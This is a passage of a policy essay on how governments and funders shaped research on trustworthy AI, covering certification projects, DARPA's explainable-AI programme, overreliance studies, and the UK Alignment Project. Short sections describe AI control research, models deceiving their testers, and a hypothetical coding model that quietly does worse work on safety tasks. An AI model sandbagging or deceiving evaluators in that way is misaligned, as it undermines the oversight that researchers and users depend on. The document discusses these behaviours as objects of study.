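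The association also runs competitions. In one, a European car manufacturer supplied data for detecting bad welds, and the "trust score" rose from 30 to 85 over more than 1,000 submissions. This score rates models and does not measure anybody's trust. The sponsor chooses which qualities count and how to measure them, and the association combines the results into one number. Depending on the weights, high marks on other qualities could offset missed defects, so a buyer would need to see the result for each quality.

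Another of its working groups contributes to international and European standards. Companies can follow these standards to comply with the AI Act, so whoever writes them partly decides how hard compliance will be. Manufacturers benefit from a standard that their existing products can meet. The association describes its members as laboratories, companies and certification firms, and does not mention trade unions, patients or consumer groups. Publishing the tools openly partly remedies this, because a critic who obtains access to a system can run the same tests as its maker.

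### Zertifizierte KI

In certification, an impartial third party checks a product against a standard. The German project Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI") set out to develop tests for such third parties. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia, not the federal government, funded it. Fraunhofer IAIS, the applied research institute that led the project, signed an agreement with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and planned to start in early 2021. According to *Certified AI*, a page by the German standards body DIN, the partners included lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists at the universities of Cologne, Bonn and Aachen, as well as about 25 associated organisations from telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade.

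This project also had a commercial purpose. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019) announced a catalogue of tests six weeks after the HLEG published its guidelines. In the announcement, state minister Andreas Pinkwart promised to make reliable technologies recognisable and to secure the quality mark "KI Made in Germany".

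The catalogue, published in 2021, covers fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. For each, developers assess the possible harm, set measurable targets, document what they did and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Maximilian Poretschkin of Fraunhofer explained the technical method in a release on the German science news service idw. The researchers specify where a system will be used, describe the space of possible inputs using features that are meaningful to people, and then search that space for errors.

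This finds faults that barely change the average. Suppose the inspectors of the care-home robot vary four features, such as the colour of the tablet and the clarity of the resident's speech, and each has five values, giving 625 combinations. If all are equally common and the robot always fails on one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points, but one resident may get the wrong tablet every morning. With 10,000 test reminders, the inspectors would have 16 for each combination, enough to notice the failure.

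No certificate appears to have followed. At the Hannover trade fair, Fraunhofer IAIS (2022) said the project was developing test procedures suitable for standards, in view of the coming AI Act. Fink, Helmer and colleagues still described its work in *Trustworthy AI Operations* (2026) as developing and standardising criteria, methods and tools. This is hardly all the researchers' fault, since certifiers need an agreed standard and most of the European ones are unfinished. The French programme also signed an agreement in 2022 with VDE, a German technology organisation, to create a joint certification label. In 2024, IRT SystemX still called it a future label.

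### How DARPA measured appropriate trust

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, approached the problem from the user's side. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for AI that people could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define appropriate trust and reliance as a user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. An evaluator can score a team against this definition, but not against the EU's expected outcome of "transparency and trust".

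In its budget request to Congress, DARPA (2019) described the purpose differently, writing that systems must explain themselves so that developers, users and senior leaders "feel confident enough to deploy and use" them. The agency put $11.1 million into the programme in 2017, $17.4 million in 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and asked for $26.1 million for 2020, about $73 million in all. Like the European funders, DARPA wanted its systems to be used, but under the target it had given its researchers, an explanation could fail by making people too confident.

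In DARPA's explainable AI programme, eleven teams built systems that explain themselves, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, told applicants to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each team building a system. The teams chose their own test problems for the first 18 months and then moved to common ones. DARPA did not let applicants bid to be the evaluator, a role that went to the Naval Research Laboratory, whereas robot makers who fill in RoboCompass assess themselves.

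The tests used two kinds of task. In one, an analyst decides which of the items that an AI system has picked out of a mass of video and other data are worth pursuing. In the other, an operator looks back at what a simulated drone did and decides which future missions to give it. Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the experiments:

- the system with its explanations
- the same system without them
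- the same system with partial explanations
- a standard system that cannot explain itself

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation, while comparing with the standard system shows whether making the AI explainable has reduced its accuracy. The evaluators measured how satisfied users were with the explanation, how well they could predict the system, how well they did the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately. A user can score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. For example, a resident may like hearing "Take the white tablet, because it is morning" and correctly predict what the robot will say tomorrow, without noticing that the doctor has changed the prescription.

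### What the programme found

Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its last phase, summarised it in 2021. Its user studies involved 12,700 people, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance through an online platform. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek reports that users preferred systems that explain their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Users trusted the system much more when they could also give it advice than when they only received explanations.

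The result about wrong answers matters most for appropriate trust, and it is encouraging. But Turek's summary gives no figures for how often people followed wrong answers with and without explanations, although the programme's own definition required them. Preference and trust are attitudes, and both could rise while people followed more of a system's mistakes. The advice result is more reassuring, because in the driving experiments the users' advice also made the car safer.

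People can understand how a system behaves without knowing whether it is right. In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They were then better at predicting the algorithm's output than at identifying the condition itself. Being able to predict the output would help a developer check the algorithm, but a patient needs the radiologist to notice when the output is wrong.

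Some of the most useful results were about the systems themselves. One team compared the part of a picture an image classifier was using with the evidence it had used in training, and corrected its answers when the two didn't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A separate tool helped people identify classifiers that an attacker had secretly trained to fail when a certain pattern appears, and a person using it did better than the automated detectors of the time. This tool could keep a system out of use, which a serious test of trustworthiness should be able to do.

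DARPA's work on explanations produced a public toolkit, XAITK, and led to a second programme, Assured Autonomy, which DARPA called "an outgrowth" of that work. Researchers in the second programme developed ways to guarantee that a machine that learns stays within safety limits, and to keep checking while it operates. Such a guarantee protects even people who never read an explanation. DARPA spent $15.7 million on Assured Autonomy in 2018, almost as much as it spent on explanations that year.

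### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people working with an AI system perform better when its answers come with explanations. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further compared with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations also made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

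Average performance can hide this problem. Suppose an AI system is right 80 times in 100, and without explanations a user follows 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, both rates rise by 15 points. The user now follows 68 right answers instead of 56, and 13 wrong ones instead of 10. The overall score will probably improve, and so will any measure of trust. But the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the system got worse, or if one wrong answer could be fatal, the extra reliance would do harm.

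In the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its estimates if it used only a few facts about each flat. But seeing how the model worked made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

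Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the system also showed which parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was 9.1 points lower than when they worked alone, which was not a significant improvement. The explanations did not reduce accuracy further, but they gave little protection, even though they could have shown the clinicians that the system was using the wrong parts of the image.

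Later work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggests when explanations help. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI assistant. They relied on wrong answers less when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. If checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, they had no reason to check it. This agrees with DARPA's finding that the task must be hard enough, and may explain why DARPA's researchers saw benefits that Bansal and colleagues did not. To check an argument for why a law-school answer is correct, a reader has to do most of the question.

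Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots in 2025. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations raised reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check. Ahn (2025) notes that most research on how explanations suit different users covers a single context, so designers should be careful about applying these results in a hospital or care home.

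In a funding application, a robot that tells a resident "white tablet, because it is morning" would count as giving an explanation, although she can only believe it or not. A robot that displays today's line of the medication chart beside a photograph of the tablet would also count, and it lets her check for herself in a few seconds.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to think first, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. The 199 participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A funder who judged such designs by user acceptance would therefore tend to choose the ones that do least to prevent overreliance.

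### Certificates for general-purpose models

Responsible AI UK concluded that general-purpose models are hard to certify because they have no fixed domain. The German researchers' method of searching the inputs for errors also becomes impractical for such models. The robot's four features gave 625 combinations, but ten such features would give almost ten million, and a chatbot's inputs vary in many more ways than that. Companies also replace these models every few months, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next.

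In Germany, Poretschkin's group has published a white paper on generative AI. In France, IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* announces a 48-month project on trust in generative and hybrid AI, with six industrial and three academic partners. The partners will study about ten industrial uses, so the results will apply to those uses and not to the underlying model.

Narrow products have a different problem, because a company can use a certificate to win customers even if the inspectors never checked what matters. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the EU's safety mark for years while filling many of them with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified PIP's quality system. Its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or the business records that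 would have shown PIP's purchases. The fraud came to light in 2010, after doctors reported an unusually high number of ruptures and French inspectors visited the factory.

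## Public funding for AI safety research

Some faults in advanced AI systems may be as hard to notice as the industrial silicone in PIP implants, which patients could not detect, at least until an implant ruptured. In recent years, several governments have begun paying researchers to find or prevent such faults. Researchers call this field AI safety. It includes "alignment", which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In its 2018 draft guidelines, the HLEG asked Europe to invest in similar research, but it cut the request from the final version.

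### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It is a directorate of the science and technology ministry. Its staff do their own research, award grants to outsiders and test advanced models, often before companies release them.

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reports that the change brought a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security. Ministers also announced a team on criminal misuse and said that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Faults like the facial-analysis errors that the European Commission cited in its White Paper therefore fell outside the Institute's main work.

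The change made alignment a higher priority. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, the agenda published that May put more emphasis on technical solutions, including better safeguards, alignment and control. It also covered cyber attacks, crime, autonomous systems and AI's influence on people's opinions. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had adjusted its programme to "government and international priorities" as well as to changes in AI. Ministers can therefore affect which risks it studies, as they did with bias.

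### Who wrote the Alignment Project's agenda

On 30 July 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the project's first backers, including UKRI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

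The Institute's staff and their collaborators wrote the research agenda. Benjamin Hilton, the Institute's head of alignment and a former Treasury official, posted several chapters under his own name. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)*, by Stastny, Korbak and colleagues (2025), covers AI control, which is research on preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. One co-author, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in the subject.

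*UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2025, describes how the team looks for research problems. The researchers sketch a safety case, similar to Confiance.ai's assurance cases. They look for steps in the argument that nobody knows how to justify and try to turn each gap into a well-defined problem for an existing field. A mathematician can work on such a problem without first becoming an expert on AI.

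In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the team reduced its aims to two questions. How can people stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them? And how can people design systems that do not attempt them in the first place? The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work into eleven areas:

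- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards
- cognitive science
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- the design of benchmarks and evaluations
- methods for adjusting a trained model and drawing out its abilities
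- AI control

None of these headings concerns what the public thinks of AI.

The team chose areas that it thought other safety researchers underrated. It admitted that some areas had much more detail than others, largely because its own staff and collaborators had worked on them, and asked readers not to take the detail as a sign of importance. But applicants probably found it easier to write a proposal in an area with a long list of ready questions. Applicants could also propose other problems, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* referred them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood for ideas.

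### How the Institute chose its projects

Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted an expression of interest, including up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on what they would deliver. Assessors judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with help from an assigned "research sponsor". A panel that excluded these sponsors assessed the full applications. Each outside funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

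None of the five criteria mentions trust or uptake, so applicants could not gain marks by promising to improve public attitudes to AI, as they could under some Horizon Europe topics. The guidance advises applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators, but only those related to developing and using AI safely.

More than 800 expressions of interest arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The timetable allowed a week to sort them. The Institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026, so fewer than one applicant in 13 succeeded. By then new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the fund to £27 million, almost as much as UKRI's investment in Responsible AI UK. That would average £450,000 per project if all of it went to the 60.

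The Institute described three of the projects in detail. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, and the researchers will test whether this lets them steer training towards safer models. A negative result is possible and would still be useful.

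A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is applying the theory of incentives to AI. Among other things, it is studying what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets, which they cannot do with people.

LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible. The system also tracks where its information came from and how reliable it is.

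The AI Security Institute had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. It later announced in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It already had two smaller schemes, described in its *Grants*: a Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project, and 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals and energy grids. The alignment researchers have had their grants for less than a year, so it is too early to judge their results.

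Private funding can now exceed all of this public funding. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, later announced that the alignment research organisation Resolution had received $160 million (about £120 million) from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

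The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what another AI system was about to do. Experts would first write a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid and state precisely what must not happen to it. The gatekeeper would then have to prove that the proposed action kept the risk below an agreed limit.

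ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: tools for writing such models and checking the proofs, AI trained to use the tools, and trials in real industries. It dropped the second area in 2025, while it was choosing a team to train the AI. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that many of the abilities they had meant to develop would probably appear soon anyway. A colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the selection ended after the two called ARIA's chief executive.

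The decision moved £18 million from training to the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the trials will now focus on cybersecurity. Dalrymple has since handed over the leadership.

ARIA was right to stop paying for something it expected to get for free, and a Horizon Europe work programme, drawn up one or two years in advance, could hardly have changed so quickly. But very few people made the decision. The programme's aim has also become more modest. Software that attackers can't break into is valuable, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI system will behave as people intend.

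### Europe and the United States

In the EU, the law partly determines which AI safety topics receive public funding. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable ones because of their "systemic risk". In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside experts to help it assess such risks. Four of the six contracts covered the dangers named in the EU's code of practice for these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The other two covered wider social risks and software for testing AI agents. The contractors have less freedom than researchers with a grant, but they report to an office that can act on what they find.

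Horizon Europe's spending on AI safety research is hard to count because officials usually combine it with other research on trustworthy AI. ELSA, a network on safe and secure AI that began in 2022, works on technical robustness, privacy and human oversight. Its results may help make general-purpose models safer, but they apply equally to narrow systems such as a program that analyses X-rays. The budget of the 2026 initiative on trustworthy AI services also can't be counted as safety spending.

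In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that the White House called for more AI safety research in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project. The White House wanted DARPA to lead work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and argued that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence. In June 2025, the US government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

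### The reasons governments give

Governments justify spending on AI safety research by arguing that it could prevent harm, protect national security, or make people confident enough to use AI. Ministers made the argument about confidence for the Alignment Project in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the Institute's testing, research and technical standards, and gave a similar reason for the wider package.

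| Spending | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, described by the AI minister | "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" | Confidence and adoption |
| Alignment Project, described to applicants | "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned systems" | Harm avoided, security |
| Treasury package, including £120 million for the Institute | "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" | Confidence and adoption, alongside security |
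| Safeguarded AI, as revised | "accelerating improvements to societal resilience" | Harm avoided |
| AI Office contracts, under the AI Act's definition of systemic risk | "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | Harm avoided, security |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Systems whose safety "is ensured with high levels of confidence" | Harm avoided |

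The NSF used "confidence" to mean the strength of the evidence, while the Treasury used it to mean how investors feel.

British ministers gave the other reasons too. At the launch of the Alignment Project, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of "safeguarding our national security", and Irving warned that misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control. The same press release said that solving alignment would remove a major barrier to adoption and "maintain Britain's competitive edge". Ministers probably found the adoption argument useful because the government wanted economic growth.

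The ministers' argument that this research will increase trust, and therefore adoption, is still a poor one. Hardly any patients will trust a hospital's AI more because of a theorem in complexity theory. If the researchers discover that models can deceive the people who test them, trust ought to fall, and a minister who judged the Project by adoption would have to count the discovery as a failure. Fortunately, the Institute did not include the ministers' argument in its selection criteria.

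### Failures that users cannot see

Whether a funder asks for trusted systems or trustworthy ones matters largely because people's trust does not always follow a system's quality. People can respond only to faults that somebody notices, which is why feedback mattered so much to the students who talked to GPT-4.5.

Suppose the manager of a software firm thinks a new coding agent is equally likely to be sound or to botch one task in 100. Her staff give it 500 tasks and notice nothing wrong. This multiplies the odds that she has the faulty agent by (1 − f × d)ⁿ, where f is the faulty agent's failure rate, d is the share of failures that staff notice and n is the number of tasks.

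| Share of failures that staff notice | Chance that the agent is faulty after 500 tasks with no visible fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0% | 50% |

A record with no reported failures is good evidence that the agent is reliable if staff notice half the failures. If they notice almost none, she learns almost nothing from 500 tasks, although she will probably trust the agent more. A survey of her trust would give the same encouraging result for all four rows.

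In the AI Security Institute's agenda, *Learning Theory* describes models that do well at the task they were trained on but act unsafely when conditions change, an attacker writes a hostile prompt or human oversight fails. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, also in the agenda, covers work that people lack the expertise or time to check, and models that might try to deceive their testers.

A coding model might do worse work on tasks described as safety research and not disclose this. Its code could still run, so nothing would look wrong.

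Someone who gave such a model only safety tasks would have nothing to compare its work with. Researchers could find the difference by also giving it matched tasks described in another way, but few users would think to do this. Trust in the model would also fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, because users would keep trusting it if the fault got worse.

This is a strong argument for funding research on the systems themselves, but it does not apply to every fault. A nurse can discover wrong medication reminders by checking them against the chart, and for faults like these, giving people feedback may cost less than developing new mathematics. The argument also does not show that safety researchers will find the faults users miss. If a laboratory reports no hidden faults, its model may be sound, or its test may have failed to detect them.

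Researchers can partly avoid this problem by putting a known fault into a model and checking whether a test detects it. Irving and colleagues examined tests for lie detectors, tools meant to reveal when a language model says something it believes to be false. For most of the existing test models, they could not verify that the model believed the opposite of what it said, so they trained 13 models of their own.

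Other researchers hope to depend less on testing. In statements published by the AI Security Institute, two of the Alignment Project's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, recommend "provable guarantees". A proof would cover situations that no tester had tried, but only if its assumptions held in the real world.

### Whose interests safety funding serves

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised that its money would not influence the selection process. It wanted to support independent ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". The promise is credible because the Institute already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals when OpenAI joined.

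The question is harder for Anthropic and Amazon, which had backed the Project from the start, when the guidance let each funder apply its own criteria. Some funders pay for particular projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers' projects received funding through a Canadian backer. Outsiders would need to see the scores to know whether a company had promoted or blocked a proposal.

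Companies could influence the research even without affecting the selection, because the agenda's two questions are about how to make advanced systems safe, not whether companies should build them at all. A company can readily pay for research that improves its product. In May 2025, the Institute's team wrote, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This could be a reason to look for better mitigations or a reason not to build AGI, but the Project pays only for the search for mitigations. Resolution's stated purpose is a little more open, since it will use its grant either to make progress on alignment or to document the obstacles.

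The Institute also needs the companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to make them share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the Institute regained access only after 17 days. Because the Institute depends on goodwill, it has a reason not to embarrass those who provide it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in AI credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, more than the Treasury's extra money for the Institute.

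Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not want the Institute to become a research funder, because this would overstretch its technical staff. They would rather it helped build Britain's AI assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would create a new conflict of interest, because the Institute would find it hard to criticise inspectors' certificates publicly while it was responsible for helping those inspectors win business.

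The circle of experts is small. Shlegeris helped write the agenda, sits on the advisory board and runs one of the three organisations whose lists the Institute referred applicants to. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, which received a grant. The Institute did not say in its announcement whether Bengio took part in that decision. Of the other five advisers, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

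A new field has few experts, and it would be strange to exclude them. The Institute also tried to involve a wider group by organising the agenda around existing disciplines, and the grants to economists and physicists suggest that this partly worked. But people tend to think their own field is important, and no patients' group, trade union or consumer organisation sits on the board. The HLEG, despite its faults, had a consumer representative who could criticise the result publicly.

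Politicians can also use safety research to reassure people. When the government announced the 60 grants, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said, "We've built strong safety foundations", and added that the country could therefore start to enjoy the benefits of AI. The projects had barely begun, so they could not support that claim.

Nine months later, the Institute gave a very different assessment in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and had the rest published. This is good evidence that neither the Institute nor the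 government was simply using safety research to calm the public.

An institute that studies danger may have the opposite interest, since alarming findings can help it obtain money and influence. This is a reason for people outside the Institute to check its conclusions as well as the companies'. It does not make the letter wrong, and its authors wrote that they remained "highly uncertain".

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange from the committee hearing that shows how difficult this could be. Liam Byrne, an MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A publicly funded evaluator could face the same problem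 if it needed a company's permission to publish.

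## How far funders' aims shaped the research

Nearly every funder in this history wanted people to use the machines, but researchers used the money in very different ways. The table gives each aim in the funder's words where possible, and otherwise in the researchers' words.

| Programme | Stated aim | What researchers measured | Who chose the questions | Could the result be "do not use this"? | Did anyone change a system? |
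|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertfordshire and Georgia experiments | Acceptance of home robots, trust in rescue robots | Whether people follow a faulty robot | The researchers | Yes | No, the researchers created the faults |
| REELER | "Radical changes" in how engineers design robots | How makers work and whom they overlook | Social scientists | Yes, but hard to say publicly of a named robot | None named |
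| Robotics4EU | "A more widespread adoption" | Opinions, developers' ratings of their own robots | The Commission, then a team led by a consultancy | Not part of the plan | None reported |
| THEMIS 5.0 | Responsible uptake | Accuracy, fairness, risks | Researchers, after asking users | Yes | None reported |
| UK TAS programme | Removing barriers to trust and use | Performance, security, attitudes | UKRI set the subjects, researchers the questions | In some projects | New security designs, tested in simulation |
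| Confiance.ai | "A climate of trust and acceptability" | Accuracy, robustness, monitoring | Companies and research institutes | Yes | Yes, a bottle counter |
| Zertifizierte KI | A German quality mark | Errors across the range of inputs | Fraunhofer and its partners | Yes, by refusing a certificate | None reported |
| DARPA's explainable AI | "Appropriately trust" | Users' performance, predictions and trust | DARPA, with a separate evaluator | Yes, of an explanation | Yes, experimental classifiers |
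| Alignment Project | Reducing risks from misaligned systems | Too early | The Institute's staff and collaborators | Of a method, but not of advanced AI as such | Too early |

A project's stated aim doesn't reliably predict what appears in the last column. French officials funded Confiance.ai to improve the climate of trust, and its engineers made a bottle counter work at night. Robotics4EU had a similar aim, but its team mostly collected opinions and had no robots to improve. Confiance.ai also had fifteen times Robotics4EU's budget, and its partners owned the systems they worked on. Builders can change a robot in response to opinions they hear themselves, as happened with the care robot ASTRO.

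None of the main published results in the nine rows advise against using a named product. Giving such advice was not part of some teams' work. Other teams could have reached such a result, and if they did, a company may have kept it private.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of this research make three claims and often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. Krüger and Wilson mainly criticize what officials and others write, while Carli and Najjar criticize what roboticists study. Metzinger charges that trustworthy AI is marketing, which implies that customers are reassured without good reason.

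| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the cases supply |
|---|---|---|
| Funders asked for acceptance | The wording of a fair sample of calls | Clear examples from the EU, but none in the Alignment Project's selection criteria |
| Researchers studied acceptance | What they measured | True of Robotics4EU and of DAISY's main objective, untrue of Confiance.ai and most TAS nodes |
| The research produced unwarranted trust | People's reliance before and after, with the system's performance | Nothing direct |

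The claim about funders is the easiest to support because anyone can read the calls for proposals. But funders who mention acceptance in a call often ask for better systems in the same paragraph, so a critic can quote either aim. The assessors' comments would show which aim they scored higher, but the Commission sends those comments only to the applicants.

The claim about unwarranted trust is the most serious and has the least evidence. Testing it in a care home would require counting how many wrong reminders residents followed before and after a project's exhibition or publicity. None of the programmes tested its own activities this way. Laboratory experiments show that apologies and flattery can raise reliance on a bad adviser, so the harm is possible. But Robotics4EU's discussions left people less positive about robots, and the label "trustworthy" hardly affected the drivers in Dorsch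 and Deroy's experiment.

Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, objects that designers treat trust as something they can engineer through dashboards and clever interfaces, and cites research in which people withdraw their trust when they feel manipulated. If that reaction is typical, a clumsy campaign to build trust would waste public money and might lower trust.

### What it costs to move a scientist

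Whether a call about acceptance leads to research about acceptance depends on how far funding can change what researchers study. Myers (2020) studied this in *The Elasticity of Science* at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Scientists can propose their own topics to the NIH or answer a request for applications, a call with a set subject and its own budget.

Myers used an algorithm to score how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call, giving more weight to rare terms. The analysis treats applying as a decision with a cost. In simplified form, a scientist's expected payoff is

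V = W(s, p, n) − C(s)

where s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier work, p is the money available and n is the expected number of competitors. W is the expected gain from applying and C is the cost of entering. Including n matters because a generous call attracts rivals, which makes it less attractive than its budget suggests.

Moving a scientist one standard deviation away from their usual work took about four times as much expected funding. An early version of Myers's paper put the increase at $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small distance. In an online appendix, Myers illustrates it with vaccine trials in rhesus monkeys, where it is roughly a change from one virus to another. Money attracted applicants, but similarity to their usual work mattered far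 more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

On these figures, Robotics4EU's whole annual budget of about €0.9 million would have paid for about one small change of topic by one medical laboratory. But Myers attributes part of the cost to equipment that often costs more than $100,000 a piece, and philosophers and survey researchers need little of it. NIH staff also use these calls to fill gaps in neglected areas, which scientists may have avoided for good reasons. Redirecting research on robot ethics is therefore probably cheaper than redirecting research on vaccines, though Myers's data cannot show by how much.

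Politicians' aims can also lose influence before they reach researchers. The US Congress regularly asks the NIH for research on particular diseases, but NIH staff rarely write a call about only one topic. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the NIH included it in a broader call on countermeasures against many pathogens. Similarly, British ministers defended the Alignment Project as a way to increase adoption, but applicants could ignore that aim.

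A Swedish study suggests that funding calls can influence the research of applicants who are rejected. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with similar scientists who had not applied. The applicants' research moved closer to the subject of the call, and rejected applicants shifted about as much as funded ones.

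Writing a proposal may commit people to an idea, or scientists who were already moving in that direction may have been more likely to apply. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these two explanations. If writing a proposal does have this effect, the Alignment Project's agenda may have redirected the work of some of its more than 700 unsuccessful applicants without the Institute having to fund them.

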